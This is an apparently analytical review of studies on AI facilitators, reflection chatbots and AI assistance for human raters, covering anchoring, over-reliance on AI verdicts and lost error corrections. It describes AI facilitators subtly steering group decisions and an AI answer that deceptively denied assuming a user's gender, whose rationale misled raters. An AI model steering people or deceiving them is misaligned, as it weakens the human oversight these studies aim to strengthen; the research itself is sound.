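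The members were delighted, and Bear wrote "proud of us haha". They would probably have rated the discussion as satisfying and fair, since everybody had a say and nobody objected. But nobody argued for the orphans, although the facilitator twice asked whether anyone wanted to. Satisfaction and perceived fairness depend largely on how people treat each other, so a group can rate a discussion highly on both without having weighed any objections. A developer who trained facilitators on such ratings would reward pleasant discussions whether or not they were reflective.

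The round is weaker evidence for anchoring. All three members already preferred the animal charities, and Bear moved to 50/50 before the facilitator formally proposed it, so they might have chosen that split anyway.

### How solid is the steering result?

Nine charities and two strategies give 18 comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. The reported p-value is below 0.001, which would survive a correction for 18 tests if each group counted as one observation. But the three people in a group had just agreed on a split, so their allocations are nearly identical. If the test counted them separately, a p-value of 0.001 could be about 0.06 after accounting for that similarity. The comparison also uses final allocations without subtracting the initial ones. Different groups discussed the women's fund in each condition, so part of the gap may have existed before the discussion.

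Even if the drop is real, anchoring on unusual proposals doesn't fully explain it. Repeating such proposals should lead some groups to give the charity more and others less. For the average to fall, the facilitators must have repeated low proposals more than high ones, or groups must have followed the low ones more readily, and the study doesn't establish either. Parisi and colleagues note that the shifts were larger for charities whose allocations varied more. This is consistent with anchoring, but chance differences are also larger when allocations vary more.

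The drop was also larger with the facilitator that mostly asked questions, whereas an effect of summaries should be stronger with the summarizer. However, the principles-based facilitator often checked whether a group really agreed, and it may have repeated the current split when it did.

Both facilitators ran on Gemini, so a bias in the model could have caused both drops. Reflection could also have caused them. A member of one unaided group found the women's charity "too vague" and wondered what the money would pay for, and a facilitator that asks for reasons might bring out more such doubts.

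Human facilitators might steer groups as much or more. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, found that human moderators who expressed views in a limited way significantly influenced participants in a real group decision. The charity study had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether AI steers more than people do. But a single model could push thousands of groups the same way, unlike a variety of human moderators.

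### How an accurate summary can steer

Suppose three people want to give a charity 0%, 30% and 40%. A facilitator could say that one member would give it nothing and ask whether the others are comfortable with that, or say that two members would give it about a third and ask whether the other member is comfortable with that. Both summaries are accurate, so fact-checking would not flag them, and neither contains an argument. But they give the group different numbers to consider and leave it to different people to object.

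Earlier research makes it plausible that this matters. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that anchors had a large overall effect on people's judgments. Random or incidental numbers had weaker or no effects, but a split proposed by a group member is neither random nor incidental. De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, found that anchors affected cooperative groups, though less so when members had to account for how they reached their decision. The anchors influenced individuals' own preferences early on. People in the charity study had chosen an allocation before the discussion, which may have protected them somewhat.

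Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular than it is. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments from a focus group about preserving open land. They estimated the group's support at 4.7 out of 7 after reading one favorable comment from one person, 5.4 after three from the same person, and 6.2 after three from different people. One person's repetition had about half the effect of two additional supporters. The result held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. A facilitator that keeps returning to one member's proposal could have a similar effect, although these students were outsiders reading a few comments, not members of the group.

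The payout rule gave participants another reason to adopt a repeated number. Agreement increased their influence over the donations, and a split that everyone had just seen was easy to agree on, even if nobody thought it was best. Some final allocations may therefore have been compromises that left people's own judgments unchanged.

To test the proposed mechanism directly, researchers could have the facilitator restate one randomly chosen member's split and see whether the group moves toward it. A newer study, *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier one, instead had a language model write its own facilitation rules after studying recorded discussions, including some about charities. The rules favor a single focused question over numerical templates that could anchor the group. In live discussions, the new facilitator sent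 about 25% fewer messages than facilitators with handwritten instructions, and participants felt about equally heard. The study had no control groups without a facilitator, so it is still unknown whether the new facilitator changes what groups decide.

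## A chatbot that asks questions before people judge

A chatbot can also question people one at a time before they talk to anyone else, asking what they think, what they are assuming and how an opponent might argue. This would be easy to add to AI training, because raters already work alone. But researchers disagree about whether people can think an issue through by themselves or need someone to argue with.

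### Can people deliberate alone?

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks people can deliberate in their own heads. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (Goodin, 2000), he proposes this for societies too large for everyone to talk to everyone else. People would imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask what each would say about a proposal. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase, which involved a lot of private thinking, than in the formal discussion. However, this was a single jury, and the information phase also gave people new facts, so private thinking may not have caused the change.

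Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, defend the opposite view. They rely on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which Mercier developed with Dan Sperber. It holds that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and evaluate their arguments, not to correct their own beliefs in private. People look for arguments that support what they already think, but they have an interest in checking whether other people's arguments are sound. Someone thinking alone mostly produces arguments rather than evaluating other people's, so they tend to defend the view they started with.

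What people reflect on may also matter. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, in which people rated their understanding of objects such as zippers, wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them, and then gave lower ratings. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied this to policies such as a flat tax. After people tried to explain how a policy would work, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, and their positions became slightly more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

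The effect on moderation may not be real. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three replication attempts, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a questioning chatbot on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by local police, and ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

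Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to the chatbot about their view. Some wrote a short statement answering three prompts, which asked for their view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same activity, and gave a final rating.

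The chatbot users saw the same three prompts as the writers, so the main difference between these conditions was the conversation. The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. Its instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time and barred it from persuading, praising or criticizing users, or trying to make them less extreme. It did not supply facts, and if a user asked for one, it suggested a search.

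The chatbot did more than ask questions, however. Its instructions allowed it to "introduce one competing consideration directly", gave it the user's initial rating, and told it to spend the last two minutes summing up the user's viewpoint. It therefore had some choice over which assumptions to question, which objection to raise and how to word the user's position. According to the argumentative theory, people thinking alone lack objections from others, so the chatbot could help by supplying one, but the objection could also steer the user's judgment.

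### How to score a discussion

The main outcome was the quality of the group discussion, which Li and colleagues measured with a lightly adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index. Political scientists introduced the index in 2003, basing it on Habermas's ideas about how people should argue. A language model scored each message about the policy on seven dimensions and added up the seven scores. A group's score is the average of these totals.

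| Dimension | Scale | What earns the top score | Chatbot minus video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what others have said | 0.00 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete reasons | +0.06 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good | +0.01 |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about the people affected | +0.02 |
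| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about others' proposals | +0.01 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it | +0.08 |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Seeking common ground on the policy itself | +0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.23 points per message, or 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.39 points. This is equivalent to one message in four or five earning an extra point, for example by giving a complete reason instead of an incomplete one. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group.

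The chatbot groups also scored 0.19 points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the groups that had answered the written prompts, but this difference is less certain. It narrowly misses statistical significance when each group member, instead of each message, counts equally. The written-prompt groups did no better than the video groups. None of the seven dimensions on its own differed significantly between the chatbot and video groups, so it is unclear which aspects of the discussions improved.

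The chatbot raised scores by 0.27 points over the video in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposite sides, compared with 0.03 points in the other 88 groups. This may be because people get more chances to respond to counterarguments when someone in the group disagrees with them. But the range for the 88 groups runs from −0.27 to 0.32, so the effect there could be just as large. Most of those groups were also discussing public broadcasting, so the topic may explain the difference.

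Participants can score high without changing their minds. Li and colleagues describe two who strongly opposed facial recognition throughout. One, who had answered the written prompts, averaged 3.8 points per message and talked in the discussion about police officers abusing license-plate cameras. The other, who had used the chatbot, averaged 7.4 and raised similar worries, but acknowledged that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people.

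Weighing objections is part of reflective judgment as defined here, so the index comes closer to measuring reflection than ratings of satisfaction or agreement do. But it can't distinguish someone who has weighed an objection from someone who has just learned to mention it.

### The same model judged the discussions

Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions. The judge did not see which activity a group had done. But chatbot users may have picked up some of the model's ways of setting out a trade-off, and the model may give higher scores to messages that resemble its own writing.

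In Li and colleagues' checks, Gemma gave nearly the same scores on three separate runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was fair. A second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescored every message, and the two models' group scores had a correlation of 0.88. That is high, but the chatbot's effect is small enough that the remaining disagreement could explain it. The effect, 0.31 standard deviations, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in group scores, while a correlation of 0.88 leaves 23% of the variation unshared between the models. A better test would be whether the effect remains when Gemini's scores replace Gemma's, but Li and colleagues report only how well the two models agree.

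Three people also scored each message in a sample of 108. Their combined scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 and were within one point of them 48% of the time. The correlation was 0.49 for respect for counterarguments, where the chatbot groups gained most. These checks suggest that Gemma's scores reflect something people recognize as quality. But the sample had only 36 messages from each condition, too few to show whether Gemma overrated messages from people who had talked to the chatbot.

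### What solitary writing did

People who answered the written prompts ended up with more extreme positions than people who watched the video, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3. The argumentative theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak. The result was barely significant, and it was one of 18 comparisons that Li and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. The written-prompt group was not significantly more extreme than the chatbot group, and its difference from the video group disappeared after the discussion.

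Writing also made people less confident that they understood the policy. They rated their understanding 0.30 points lower than people who had watched the video. About 42% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of chatbot users, and the people who admitted a gap accounted for the drop. Feeling less knowledgeable was associated with more extreme positions, if anything, whereas Fernbach and colleagues would predict that it makes people more moderate. Admitting a gap didn't lead to better arguments in the discussion either.

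Chatbot users felt they understood the policy about as well as video watchers did, but nobody tested what participants actually knew. The writers rated their understanding lower, and their ratings may have been more accurate.

The mix of views in a group had a clearer effect on extremity than how members had prepared. Positions became 0.32 points more extreme during the discussion in groups without opposing members, but barely changed in divided groups.

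### When opinions moved

| | Chatbot | Written prompts | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from first to final rating (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video had nothing to do with the policies, so the 17.4% of its viewers who changed their rating shows how often ratings change without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 13 of the 30 percentage points in the first row.

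Some of the movement may have come from facts that people looked up. Chatbot users were more likely than others to say they had searched for outside information, and those who searched moved by an average of 0.76 points before the discussion. This group was small, and because its members chose to search, they may already have been more open to changing their minds.

By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their first ratings. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. They add that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot could subtly steer them, and call for further audits.

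However, the chatbot could still be steering people even if both groups move the same distance on average, because they may move in different directions. Suppose 40 of 100 video watchers move one point toward a policy and 40 move one point away, while 80 of 100 chatbot users move one point away. Both groups move 0.8 points on average, but average support stays the same among video watchers and falls by 0.8 points among chatbot users.

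Li and colleagues have more relevant evidence. They report that the direction of change from first to final rating did not differ across conditions, which counts against a strong lean in the chatbot. In all three conditions combined, people moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and did not move significantly on broadcasting. But they give no figures by condition, so it is hard to say how small a lean they could have detected.

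Their inference would be stronger if the discussion had undone the chatbot's effect, but the averages suggest that most of it survived. The amount undone is half the difference between the total distance someone moved and how far they ended up from the start. For example, someone who moves two points and then one point back has moved three points in total but ends up one point from the start, so the difference is two points and the amount undone is one. Chatbot users moved 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, or 0.97 in total, and ended up 0.73 from where they started, so they undid about 0.12 points, or 29% of their initial movement. The same calculation gives 31% for video watchers, who moved 0.24 and then 0.70 points and ended up 0.79 away.

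These figures are rough because the averages are statistically adjusted. But they suggest the totals came out equal because people in the other conditions caught up during the discussion, not because chatbot users went back to their first answers. The discussion also wasn't a strong test of the chatbot's influence, since the other members of each group had talked to the same chatbot.

A rater who judges AI outputs would normally have no discussion afterward, so the developer would record the second rating. At that point in the study, chatbot users had moved furthest from their first ratings, and the other participants had not yet caught up. The direction of this movement is what matters for AI training, but Li and colleagues report only its size. They could find the direction from their existing data by comparing the average change in each condition, counting moves toward the policy as positive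 and moves against it as negative. An even better test would use chatbots with different leanings.

Even an unbiased chatbot can change the overall result. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters favor one answer, and the chatbot raises the best objection to each person's view. If a tenth of the people on each side switch, eight leave the majority and two join it, so the majority shrinks from 80 to 74. This may well be an improvement if the objections are good, but the shift results from a decision about how the chatbot should behave, and a developer should report that.

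### Reflective dialogue as preference data

A developer could also use the conversation as training data. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that interviews one person and then acts as that person's reward model. They tested it with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged whether a character collecting apples in a simple grid world was behaving respectfully toward others, and nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could cause harm.

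The system first shows the person a few varied examples and asks for comments. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they might consider, and the person says whether these matter. If their view has changed, they can revisit the examples. The system then asks about the case it is least sure of. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the person would judge new cases.

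After the dialogue, participants judged 50 cases themselves, and Blair and colleagues used some of these to test the system's predictions. On respect, the system was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that had people's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. On the car dilemmas, the figures were 65% and 53%, but with only nine participants, the true gain could be from 4 to 27 points.

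These results show that the dialogue helped a model predict people's later answers, but not that people judged any better. Participants gave the test answers after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. If the system suggests that picking up garbage before taking apples is respectful, and a participant applies this idea to the 50 cases, a model given the conversation will predict those answers well, whether the participant was convinced by a good idea or just went along with it.

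The system's suggestions probably don't explain the whole gain. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back over the examples, so most may just have explained an existing view more fully. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have some participants judge the cases before the dialogue, or randomly vary which features the system suggests.

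The dialogue also took a long time for the results it produced, averaging 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. On the car dilemmas, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue system. At the speed participants worked, 30 answers took about seven minutes. On respect, the network reached only 59% with the same number of answers, which was worse than the dialogue system. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, and a newer model would probably produce better results from the same conversation.

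### Annotating the decisions behind an answer

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts reflection without a conversation. The system lays out the possible answers to a request as a tree of decisions. If a landlord asks how to push out a tenant with no formal lease, the first decision is what the landlord is trying to do, the next is what harm helping might cause, and later ones are whether to refuse and how to word the answer. Trees for this kind of task averaged 173 decisions and 394 answers.

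Five computer science graduate students tried it. Each spent about ten minutes ranking four answers to a controversial request, then wrote the ideal answer and the factors an assistant should consider. Next, they spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised what they had written. Two changed their ideal answer, two kept their refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the same answer but added three factors. Three became more confident and two became less confident.

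One student considered a request to polish an essay calling European colonization a blessing for indigenous people. The student first wanted the assistant to refuse, then thought an exception for class exercises might be reasonable, but returned to refusal because people could easily use the exception as a workaround. The final verdict was the same as the first, but the student had now considered a serious objection to it, which a record of only the preferred answer would not show.

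Ye and colleagues measured whether participants revised their work and how they described the experience. They chose not to score the revisions against an outside standard, so we don't know whether the revised versions were better. The study also had no comparison group that spent another 35 minutes thinking without the tree, and people often improve a draft when they return to it.

The tree's selection and ordering of options could also steer people. Ye and colleagues designed this set of trees with one AI alignment researcher, and an automated check looked for missing options. In another part of the study, a participant who used a tree to write a philosophy essay worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but found the tree helpful in the end.

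Paid raters may not want to reflect this much. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to judge the fairness of two short texts and explain in writing how their background had shaped their view. The study did not use a chatbot. One worker called a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it required native English speakers and could exclude people who were fluent in a second language. Others gave minimal or irrelevant answers, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision not to put in more effort. Some found it painful to revisit personal experiences. The task took 32 minutes on average. Reflection prompts may therefore work best for the raters who would have been most careful anyway, and a developer who removed everyone else's answers would have a less representative group.

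## Raters shown evidence, verdicts or candidate answers

Reflection prompts leave raters to come up with reasons themselves. An assistant can give them more help by listing an answer's flaws, quoting sources or proposing a verdict. Researchers have studied this kind of help mostly on tasks with an answer key, where they can compare raters' performance when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

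### Critiques written by AI

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid raters to list the flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Raters who also saw up to eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt or edit, listed about 50% more flaws than raters who saw none. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

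The people who planted the flaws also judged the other critiques of their summaries. They considered 71% of the critiques from assisted raters valid, compared with 73% from unassisted raters. But assisted raters wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Help also lowered raters' average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The drop may be a fair correction if unaided raters were missing real flaws, but there were no correct ratings to compare them with, and an assistant that only criticizes is likely to lower ratings whether or not they were too high.

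Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticize computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they reported fewer imaginary bugs but didn't catch more real ones.

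McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Second reviewers who saw a critique reporting a problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers who saw no critique. The comparison is uneven because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged. There was also no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted complaints that were wrong. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases and add new ones, and that consistent new biases could make the trained model worse.

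### Fact-checking with an answer key

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured both the benefits and the harms of AI assistance to raters. They asked raters whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from answers Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024, was accurate. Three people with special training in fact-checking also judged each sentence, and their majority judgment served as the answer key.

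The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average rater.

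The AI was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences and left these 280 to people. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hardest. They split a pool of online workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the AI's output. Here are average individual accuracies for three of the groups:

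| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

I calculated the 45% from the other two figures in its row. The AI's verdict was right on about 169 of the sentences and wrong on 111. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw reasoning and verdicts did better by the equivalent of 25 sentences where the AI was right but worse by about 18 where it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained less where the AI was right but lost nothing where it was wrong.

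### Why quotations helped and verdicts misled

A rater can adopt a verdict without reading anything else. Someone who copied every verdict on these 280 sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, which is worse than working unaided. To use a quotation, the rater has to compare it with the sentence. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so a careful reader could notice when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from one.

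Raters took longer on each sentence when they saw quotations than when they worked unaided, perhaps because they followed the links to check the evidence. But nobody asked an unaided control group to spend as long, so the extra time itself may account for some of the improvement.

Confidence scores did not protect raters from wrong verdicts. On these sentences the displayed score was never above 62%, and the interface labeled such scores as low and warned in several places that the AI could be mistaken. Even so, raters who saw a verdict and a score did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. From a score of 60%, a rater can learn that the AI is often wrong on such sentences, but not which ones it got wrong. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accuracy of at least 80%, but raters still relied too much on reasoning and verdicts.

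One group saw two AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This small version of a debate produced no over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly different from that of unaided raters. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance. The model also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

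The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. The drop in raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong had a p-value below 0.001. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of assistance, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong even if none had any effect. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were misleading. Some quotations for sentences the AI judged wrongly were probably good evidence, so the study doesn't show that raters can resist a misleading selection of quotations.

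### How the combined system reached 91.3%

A majority vote needs several ratings for each sentence, so Jain and colleagues reran the quotations condition with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, the whole system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters.

Practice may explain much of this two-point gain. The new run was open to people who had taken part in the earlier experiments, but the unaided ratings in the comparison came from the first experiment, when raters were new to the task. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The combined system then reached 90.3% with no assistance and 90.5% with quotations. These last two figures are based on fewer ratings per sentence, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 91.3%.

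By this stage, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, including its confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting assistance as raters improve. The change may also reflect less capable raters dropping out between rounds, since the study compares averages instead of following individuals. Either way, an assistant that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to raters a developer employs for months.

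### When the help outweighs the harm

AI assistance can improve human review overall even when reviewers sometimes rely on it too much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against defendants who did not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers using the assistant sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

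The assistants' accuracy probably explains why this result differs from the fact-checking result. The legal assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so deferring to it usually helped. The fact-checking assistant was less accurate than people on the 280 hard sentences. To predict whether a verdict will help, a developer therefore needs to know the AI's accuracy on the particular items people will see, since its average accuracy can be misleading.

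In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so seeing the second answer did little to protect people from a wrong first one.

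In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and missed correct AI help on 3.9% of the occasions when it was available. But when more than one AI gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first answer more than 10% of the time. People may treat agreement between AI systems as independent confirmation, although the systems often make the same mistakes. Showing raters several models' verdicts could therefore increase over-reliance.

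### How overall accuracy can hide the harm

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest known suite of safety-related tasks for comparing people, AI and combinations of the two. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, three unaided and six assisted per item. The items came from eight datasets. In some, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Others covered factual questions, including some about particular cultures. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

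They tested two assistants. The first, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short rationale for each. The second, based on Gemini 3 Flash, divided the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. The human answer for each item and condition was the most common of three raters' answers.

Let $A$ be 1 when the model, working alone, answers an item correctly and 0 when it does not, and let $H$ be the same for the human answer. Shi and colleagues calculate human accuracy separately for the two cases:

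$$q_1 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=0)$$

The second quantity, $q_0$, is accuracy given that the model is wrong, or the share of the model's errors that people would correct. Overall human accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model is right:

$$\Pr(H=1) = \Pr(A=1)\,q_1 + \Pr(A=0)\,q_0$$

| Model and condition | Model right ($q_1$) | Model wrong ($q_0$) | Overall |
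|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: unaided raters | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet: raters shown candidate answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini: unaided raters | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini: raters given smaller questions | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The unaided raters are the same people in both comparisons. Their $q_0$ differs slightly because Sonnet and Gemini were wrong on different items. I calculated the $q_1$ column from other figures in the study.

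In a typical 1,000 items, Sonnet alone is right on 653 and wrong on 347. Compared with unaided raters, raters who saw candidate answers got about 48 more items right where Sonnet was right, but corrected 56 fewer of its errors (71 instead of 127). Their overall score was only eight items lower. A developer who already has Sonnet's answers learns little from a rater who repeats them, so the lost corrections matter much more than the small drop in the total.

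Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when raters often defer to the AI. If raters on a yes-or-no task defer on a fixed share of the items where they would otherwise disagree with the AI, regardless of who is right, their accuracy moves that same share of the way toward the AI's. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and unaided people 62.5%, so raters who deferred on half of those items would gain only 1.4 points. They would also correct half as many of the AI's errors.

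The same figures can show whether raters followed the AI more when it was right. The table below gives the net share of unaided raters' mistakes that assistance corrected when the AI was right, and the net share of their correct answers that assistance made wrong when the AI was wrong. The fact-checking rows use individual ratings, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Assistance | Mistakes fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
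|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking: search results and quotations | 28% | None |
| Fact-checking: the same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 51% | About 27% |
| Eight datasets: candidate answers | 31% | 44% |
| Eight datasets: smaller questions | 51% | 40% |

On this measure, the fact-checkers who saw reasoning and verdicts showed some judgment, since they followed the AI about twice as readily when it was right as when it was wrong. Raters who saw candidate answers followed it more readily when it was wrong. One reason is that the comparison uses the answer each model gave on its own, which wasn't always the answer the assistant showed. On the two factual datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. On one of these, a set of difficult search questions, candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points.

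### What may have caused the drop in corrections

The differences between these conditions may not be effects of the assistance. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from the records whether they assigned raters at random. Some of the groups were also small. On the household-robot dataset, the human answer was correct for 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. The error rate on these plans was therefore nearly twice as high with candidate answers as without assistance. But all the unaided judgments on this dataset came from just 11 people, who may have been unusually careful.

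*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that gives some support to a causal explanation. In it, 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and made some wrong. Participants who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more of the wrong ones. People evidently defer more when disagreeing takes more work, and most interfaces for AI-assisted rating make agreeing easier than disagreeing.

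People who were skeptical of AI also caught more errors in that experiment. The researchers did not assign people's attitudes, so skeptics may have caught more because of some other trait that makes them careful. If skepticism is the cause, a developer could get more corrections by recruiting skeptics, but they would not represent the public. As in the fact-checking study, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

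The details of the eight-dataset study are consistent with raters deferring to the model. On the deception dataset, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred. The rationales may have misled them, but the wrong answers may also be naturally more tempting on these items, since unaided raters also missed most of the items the model got wrong.

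In one case, a user asked an AI which of several statements about eating disorders fit their demographic group. The AI gave an answer that only made sense if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Two of the three raters shown candidate answers did not call it deceptive, after reading a rationale that the AI's denial was truthful. The correct answer was also on their list, with a rationale that cited the AI's earlier assumption that the user was male.

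The method that split questions into smaller ones was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the culture dataset Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself. In 86.5% of sessions, it left none for the rater. Most raters were therefore reviewing a chain of AI answers and had little chance to use their own knowledge.

### Routing questions between people and AI

If assistance makes people's judgments more like the AI's, a developer could instead leave raters unaided and choose between the human and AI answers for each item. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of all items, and unaided people were right on another 12.7%. A perfect router, which picks a correct answer whenever either source has one, would therefore reach 78.0% accuracy.

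A second AI would add less to an AI's judgments than people do. On the held-out items, a perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would be right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1 to 79.1% for a choice between a model's answers and people's. People were slightly less accurate than either model, but they added more because their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes. Assistance that brings people's answers closer to the AI's reduces that advantage.

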